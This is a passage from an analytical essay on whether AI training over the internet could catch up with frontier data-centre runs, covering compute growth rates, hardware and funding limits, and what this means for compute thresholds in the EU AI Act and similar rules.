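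Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth, but even the slowest links in Google's 12-billion-parameter run were 33 times faster than a typical home upload. The method also relies on each learner reporting accurately how many tokens it has processed, because its weight rises with the square of that number. A learner that reported ten times its true count would get 100 times the weight. Google can trust these reports because it owns every learner, but in the Covenant-72B run nobody could count the contributors' tokens exactly.

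## Could internet training catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest internet training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, but that their compute had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x a year for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts these rates will last and does not expect internet training to catch up this decade.

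The waiting time depends on the gap and on the ratio of the two growth rates:

t = ln(G)/ln(r_internet/r_frontier)

G is the size of the gap, and each r is an annual growth factor. With growth factors of 20x and 5x, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years. Epoch's slightly longer figure implies a gap of about 2,000-fold, which is close to the 1,700-fold difference between Grok 4 and Consilience 40B.

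The table starts from a 1,000-fold gap. Two columns apply Epoch's estimate that a run with 10,000 replicas needs six times the compute, which in effect widens the gap to 6,000-fold. The last column also assumes that frontier growth slows to 3x a year.

| Growth of internet runs | Frontier at 5x | Frontier at 5x, sixfold penalty | Frontier at 3x, sixfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x a year | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.6 years |
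| 10x a year | 10 years | 13 years | 7.2 years |
| 7x a year | 21 years | 26 years | 10 years |
| 5x a year | never | never | 17 years |

The result depends most on the growth rate for internet runs, which is also the less certain of the two rates. Across Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x a year for the frontier, the first result varies only from 4.3 to 5.7 years. The 20x figure for internet runs comes from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which works out to 20x a year if it took 4.4 years but only 14x if it took five. The lower rate would lengthen the wait to 6.6 years.

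The 600,000-fold increase also started from a very small base. Dividing the compute of the largest runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 40 minutes. Scaling from that to a hundred good servers takes clever engineering and a few partners, but another 600,000-fold increase would take far more hardware than any network has ever gathered for training.

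### Did the 20x rate hold in 2026?

Internet training has not caught up with the frontier so far. Epoch put the largest internet runs of 2025 between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest publicly known internet run of 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range and only 1.7 times as much as Consilience. If compute had grown 20x in the year after Consilience, the largest run would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

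Starting from INTELLECT-1 gives a longer period over which to measure growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute, and its report came out 15 months later, so compute grew 5.3x a year. The frontier was growing about as fast, so the gap stayed roughly the same. If no larger internet training run appears before the end of 2026, the average since INTELLECT-1 will fall to about 2.8x a year.

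These rates are based on very few runs, so one large project could change them. But the gap may also be wider than it looks. If Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of 2026 is right, Covenant-72B used 2,700 times less training compute than that run.

Bandwidth does not seem to have caused the slowdown. Epoch had estimated that INTELLECT-1's approach could train a model eight times larger with known methods, by sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the entries. Compute-optimal training would also use eight times as many tokens, for 64 times the compute, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Exchanging data while calculation continues could add another factor of four.

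Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the predicted size, but it was trained with only about an eighth of the predicted compute. Its servers together sustained about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would have needed 20 months to reach the predicted 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The organisers had a method for training a model of this size, but too few machines to do that much training in a reasonable time.

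Epoch put the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but its 6,190 rounds took about three months. Epoch's figure is close to the combined peak 8-bit speed of all the servers submitting work, so it may be the chips' theoretical maximum. At its sustained speed, the network was about 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

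### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To judge how far internet networks could grow, Epoch looked at the largest groups of machines that strangers have already assembled. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2020. Over 100 days, that speed would give

(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about as much as GPT-4's training and a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. A single company can now do this many times over. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one site could complete more than 20 such runs every month.

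The comparison is unfair to volunteers in one respect, because their hardware has improved. Folding@home's peak averaged only about 3.5 trillion FLOP per second for each of its roughly 700,000 volunteers. The same number of people with good modern graphics cards, each doing 50 trillion useful FLOP per second, could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 60 per cent of Grok 4's training compute.

In other respects it is too generous. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay arguing for Pluralis's approach, calls Folding@home's peak temporary and notes that its normal capacity was much lower. The peak came early in the pandemic, when volunteers were helping to study a virus that threatened them, and a company's language model is unlikely to attract the same goodwill.

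Bitcoin is the more promising precedent because it pays people. Miners race to solve a numerical puzzle and earn new coins when they succeed. Epoch values their equipment at about $30 billion. It multiplies the network's total of 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second by one mining company's costs of $30 million per 10¹⁸ guesses per second. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, which Epoch says could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

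This compares only budgets, because mining machines are useless for training. As Long points out, mining involves no floating-point arithmetic. The network would need investors willing to buy $30 billion of new equipment of a completely different kind.

Long compares electricity use instead, which makes Bitcoin look much larger. Mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times the 240 megawatts that the H100s Meta planned to buy would have drawn. Long concludes that a single protocol has already gathered computing resources two orders of magnitude larger than the largest central pools. But mining hardware requires far less investment per gigawatt than AI chips.

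The ratio has also shrunk quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, a ninth of Bitcoin's figure, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needs of all the world's tracked AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Bitcoin still shows that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, but it is no longer evidence that a network would build more capacity than the AI companies.

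From these two cases, Epoch concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. The second conclusion does not follow if growth is 20x a year, because a 50-fold increase would then take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Internet runs would reach either limit well before the five years they need to catch up. After five years, the frontier would be at 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 500 times what a Bitcoin-sized investment could supply.

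### The world's stock of AI chips

A more direct limit is the number of chips that exist. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. At 400 trillion FLOP per second each, repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take

(5 × 10²⁶)/((4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶)) ≈ 145,000 H100s,

or less than 1 per cent of the running total. Even with the sixfold penalty, it would take only about 5 per cent.

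But very little of this stock is available to a volunteer network. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch suggests many chips could be idle for long periods. But supply has since tightened, the price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in 2026, and an owner with spare capacity can usually find a paying customer.

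Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but errors of that size are small compared with the growth internet training would need to catch up.

The world's AI chip capacity grew 2.6x in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A network that keeps a constant share of the world's chips can therefore grow only about 2.6x a year, which is slower than the frontier has been growing. To grow 20x a year, it would have to increase its share nearly eightfold every year. Covenant-72B used an average of 135 B200s, equivalent to about 300 H100s, or 0.002 per cent of the world's running stock of AI chips. Five years of 20x annual growth would raise that share to about half.

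### How many gaming cards would it take?

The world count leaves out the cards that ordinary people own, since Epoch AI excludes gaming hardware from its figures for NVIDIA. Suppose each card does 50 trillion useful FLOP per second. This is a reasonable figure for good cards: the contributed machines in the Pluralis-8B run averaged about 70 trillion, or around 20 per cent of their peak speed, although many of them were professional models. A run the size of Grok 4's would then need

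(5 × 10²⁶)/((5 × 10¹³) × (8.64 × 10⁶)) ≈ 1.2 million cards

working without a break for 100 days. If the frontier keeps growing 5x a year, the requirement quickly becomes unrealistic:

| Years after Grok 4 | Size of frontier run | Cards needed | Cards needed with sixfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 million | 7 million |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 million | 35 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 29 million | 170 million |
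| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 145 million | 870 million |

Faster cards would help a little. If their speed rose 30 per cent a year, the figure of 145 million would fall to 66 million. The table also assumes that a million cards could work on one model, but the methods for small nodes have worked with only about 100 at a time.

Pluralis-8B offers some evidence of how many people want to take part. Avraham and colleagues report that the run's 60 places filled within two days and stayed full, with 3.3 million requests to join. But the requests came from only 612 internet addresses, about 1,900 times fewer than 1.2 million.

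The mix of machines also moved away from gaming hardware during the run. The two gaming GPU models made up about half of the active contributors in late May and 40 per cent a month later, and the L40S data-centre chip became the most common model. More people would probably contribute cards if a network admitted everyone and paid well, but the network would then have to find the money.

### Who would pay?

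Even people who already own their hardware have to pay for electricity. Suppose a gaming card and the computer around it draw 600 watts, and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each contributor would then pay about $216 to run the computer for 100 days. For 1.2 million cards, the total would be about $250 million, half of Epoch's estimate of the total cost of training Grok 4. The sixfold penalty would raise the electricity bill to about $1.5 billion.

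Long argues that decentralised networks can save money on power because they need no central cooling, which Long puts at around 40 per cent of a data centre's operating expense, and can use cheap sources too small for a large site, such as landfill gas. These savings are real but probably too small to make up for less efficient chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, including cooling. Even with that overhead, the H100 does more than three times as much useful arithmetic per unit of electricity as the gaming card in this example.

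For owners of data-centre chips, the cost is instead the rent they give up. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out at roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, repeating Grok 4's training would cost about $700 million, or $4.2 billion with the sixfold penalty. Renting the chips used for Covenant-72B at the same rate would have cost between $1 million and $2 million.

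Covenant AI could cover a bill of that size with newly issued tokens from the Bittensor blockchain. Contributors can sell these tokens to pay for their servers, so the money ultimately comes from the buyers. A run 1,000 times larger would need buyers to spend more than a billion dollars, and they would want a reason to expect a return.

Tokens are also a risky form of payment. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its model, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the price of the network's token fell 15 per cent before partly recovering. Anyone holding tokens to pay for servers immediately lost part of that money. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused a co-founder of Bittensor of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised network. DailyCoin's *TAO Slides After Covenant AI Quits Bittensor, Alleging Centralization* reports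 that Dare also alleged that Bittensor had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects. If this is true, one person could cut off the income of everyone training a model there.

Bittensor's supporters were already discussing the underlying problem in the weeks before the split. The TAO Daily, a site that follows the network, described a shift in March from asking whether Bittensor works to asking whether it can be funded by revenue instead of newly issued tokens.

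Pluralis hopes to earn that revenue from the model itself and share it with contributors. This is a sounder basis than issuing tokens, if the model is worth paying for. But contributors would have to pay for electricity during training and earn nothing until it ended, whereas Bitcoin miners earn money as they work. The model would also have to compete with much larger ones that anyone can download for free, such as Kimi K3.

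### Optimists, sceptics and their interests

The most confident predictions come from people who stand to gain from decentralised training. Long argues that cost is not the main issue because users move to the best model. If networks can gather more computing power than any company, Long expects them to train better models and wide use to repay the higher cost. This argument depends on the claim about Bitcoin's size, and that claim has become much weaker since 2024.

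Brukhman (2026) goes further in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, describing decentralised networks as closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Brukhman commented on an early draft of Long's essay, so the two views are not independent. Training compute data also do not support the claim, since the largest internet run still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, about the same gap as when Epoch made its forecast.

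Covenant AI makes a narrower claim. Lidin and colleagues argue that their run shows open participation can work at an unprecedented scale for internet training, and suggest that it could one day become the default way to build large models. The first claim is fair, but the second would require many more participants than the run attracted. The company also had a financial interest in the tokens that it and its contributors were earning.

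Some sceptics have a commercial interest too. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that a frontier-scale decentralised network would compete with. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), he asks whether a decentralised run could ever rival the compute of a frontier run and answers "Probably not", though he expects decentralised training to narrow the gap.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of data-movement limits, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model across ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since weakened that argument, at least for models far below the frontier. The shortage of hardware and money is now a better reason than network speed to doubt that internet training could catch up.

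Organisations that favour decentralisation reach a similar conclusion about the largest runs. Gensyn, which is building its own network, estimates that a frontier run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives to the big companies. It finds that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, and argues that the alternatives do not need to match that scale.

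Being far behind in compute also matters less than it used to. Covenant-72B was trained with about as much compute as frontier models used around the start of 2021, five years before its release. Yet *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Better data and training methods, most of which anyone can copy, had roughly halved that five-year lag.

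## What follows for rules based on training compute?

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need the closest scrutiny. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

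### Why regulators count FLOP

A regulator would ideally sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, because the 6ND rule needs only the planned model size and dataset size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives three further reasons for using compute. Scaling laws link it to ability. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

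The study recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on parameters and tokens and one based on hardware. For Llama 3 405B the two differ by about 17 per cent, so a much larger gap would give a regulator reason to ask questions.

Training at a single site has also helped regulators. Kryś and colleagues note that large models have historically needed one big data centre, which is easy to detect and which few companies own. The EU threshold counts FLOP wherever they take place, so spreading a run over many sites does not exempt the model. But dispersed hardware is harder to observe, so a regulator would have more difficulty learning about a run without the developer's help.

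### Where the internet runs stand

The largest training run over the internet, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also gives a lower threshold, counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B are above this lower threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it. It brings lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and giving information to companies that build on the model, and some open-source models are exempt from part of these. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times Covenant-72B's total.

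A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the internet is conceivable. Finishing one in 100 days would take about 270 servers like Covenant's, compared with the 17 that contributed on average to its run. The organisers would have to change how nodes exchange updates, because with 270 contributions each node would download almost as much as in an uncompressed exchange. The model would also be weaker than one trained with the same compute in a single cluster. If the penalty that Epoch AI estimates for DiLoCo applied, 270 replicas would need about three times the compute of a single cluster to match it, so 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to roughly 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one cluster.

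### What growth does to a fixed threshold

When EU negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the largest known training run, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used five times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4's run used 50 times the threshold, and many less advanced models have also crossed it. By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

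Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would only postpone the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run from trends in spending, chip performance and run length, and assumes that the compute used for other models will fall below it in roughly the same pattern as in the past. This gives about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could be about 10 if investment and model development are slower, or about 80 if they are faster. Epoch counts all the models built on one pretraining run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

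The number of models matters because regulators have limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit did not grow, GovAI's forecast would mean roughly three to nine models per person. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under Epoch's central projection, more than 20 models would soon exceed even that threshold.

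Growth at the frontier also leaves scattered nodes further behind. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, a network that started at a thousandth of the frontier and doubled its compute every year would be at 1/2,500 after one year and 1/6,250 after two. Internet training therefore becomes less of a threat to rules that apply only to the newest and largest models, unless internet runs grow faster than the frontier.

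### Better algorithms push the other way

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which weakens any fixed threshold. At the improvement of 3x a year that Epoch assumes, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would take

10²⁵/3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

three years later, less than Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B itself did not gain nearly that much. It took 57 per cent of the compute of LLaMA-2-70B to reach broadly similar scores 32 months later, whereas 3x a year implies about 5 per cent. An internet project evidently doesn't get the full benefit of better methods automatically, though it can adopt any that others publish.

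The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given model are reasons to raise it. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would bring in hundreds of models, since Epoch had counted at least 324 that were probably above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025.

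France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and wanted developers to have a way to challenge the presumption of systemic risk. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The July 2026 text in *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) keeps the threshold at 10²⁵.

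The choice of threshold has large consequences for internet training. The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026 and shows how long internet runs would take to reach different thresholds. It assumes growth of either 5.3x a year, the rate measured from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or 20x a year, Epoch's older figure. Erben and colleagues suggest the third option, a threshold tied to the largest known run.

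| Threshold | Value in March 2026 | Time to reach it at 5.3x a year | Time to reach it at 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| A tenth of the largest run, rising 5x a year | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 80 years | 3.4 years |
| Constant ability, falling 3x a year since December 2023 | 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 months | 2 months |

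Training runs over the internet could therefore pass the EU's current threshold around 2028 and still be far behind the frontier. Whether that would matter depends on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of ability.

Training compute has also become a less direct measure of ability. Reasoning models perform better when they use more compute to answer, and developers train on text that other models generated, so it is unclear what the total should include. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, argues that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

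### Can governments still see who is training?

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for compute thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Training over the internet could undermine the first condition, and better algorithms could undermine the second.

Kryś and colleagues worry that governments could lose the ability to stop training runs as well as detect them. A network with no central coordinator would have no obvious owner to hold responsible and no single machine to switch off. But every large run so far has kept some central control. Kryś and colleagues also accept that the new methods do not reduce the compute a model needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

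*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a broader objection from the critic Mueller, who sees AI compute as ordinary distributed computing. On this view, governing it would require controlling all the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. The objection is strong against a rule meant to reach every capable model, but much weaker against one that covers only frontier models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if the training is spread across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and the sites and the fibre between them are large construction projects. Epoch's design for a training run across 23 sites supports this, since each site would hold about 160,000 chips.

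Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make oversight harder, because it needs less communication and so could use smaller sites with ordinary connections. This is a reasonable concern for the later stages of training but does not apply to pretraining.

Epoch draws a narrower conclusion than Mueller, that internet projects limit which models a rule can reach if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres. Today's internet training runs are all below the EU threshold, but a network as large as Folding@home at its peak, or one with Bitcoin's budget, could exceed it.

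Enforcement does not have to rely on data centres alone. The EU's duties fall on whoever places a model on the market, and a company that publishes a model under its own name is easy to find. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and using benchmark scores to identify models that probably exceeded the threshold. Benchmark scores help only once a model exists, so training over the internet is a bigger problem for rules meant to intervene during training than for rules about release. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters, but *The Closing Window* warns that this would be harder and more intrusive.

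### Would internet training spread power more widely?

Many developers of decentralised methods want to reduce the concentration of compute. Gensyn argues that frontier training now costs too much for all but the biggest companies, and that the need to recoup this money discourages researchers from sharing their work. Toth and Oprisa argue that if consumer machines can each train part of a model, networks of smaller groups could build capable models without a central data centre.

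Kryś and colleagues also see possible benefits. Cheap, collectively owned models could make people and countries less dependent on a few suppliers. Owners of private data might let models train on it if it never left their machines, which could give decentralised projects data that large companies cannot get.

Large companies can also use decentralised training methods, as Google has with Decoupled DiLoCo. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to strengthen the leading companies. People who contribute hardware don't necessarily gain control, as the organiser's role in Pluralis-8B and Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor suggest.

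Companies that publish their models' parameters now do more to spread capable AI than internet training does. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about 20 times as much pretraining compute as Covenant-72B. But those companies could stop publishing, and Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would then matter more. This is a better argument for internet training than the hope of matching the frontier, because a network could preserve some independent ability to train models without being the largest.

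It would also preserve that ability for people whom governments want to restrain. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They recommend judging it by marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do by other means. That added danger is probably small while much stronger models are free to download. It would grow if companies withdrew their open models and training runs over the internet kept improving. Decentralised training would also be most useful as a counterweight to those companies under the same conditions.
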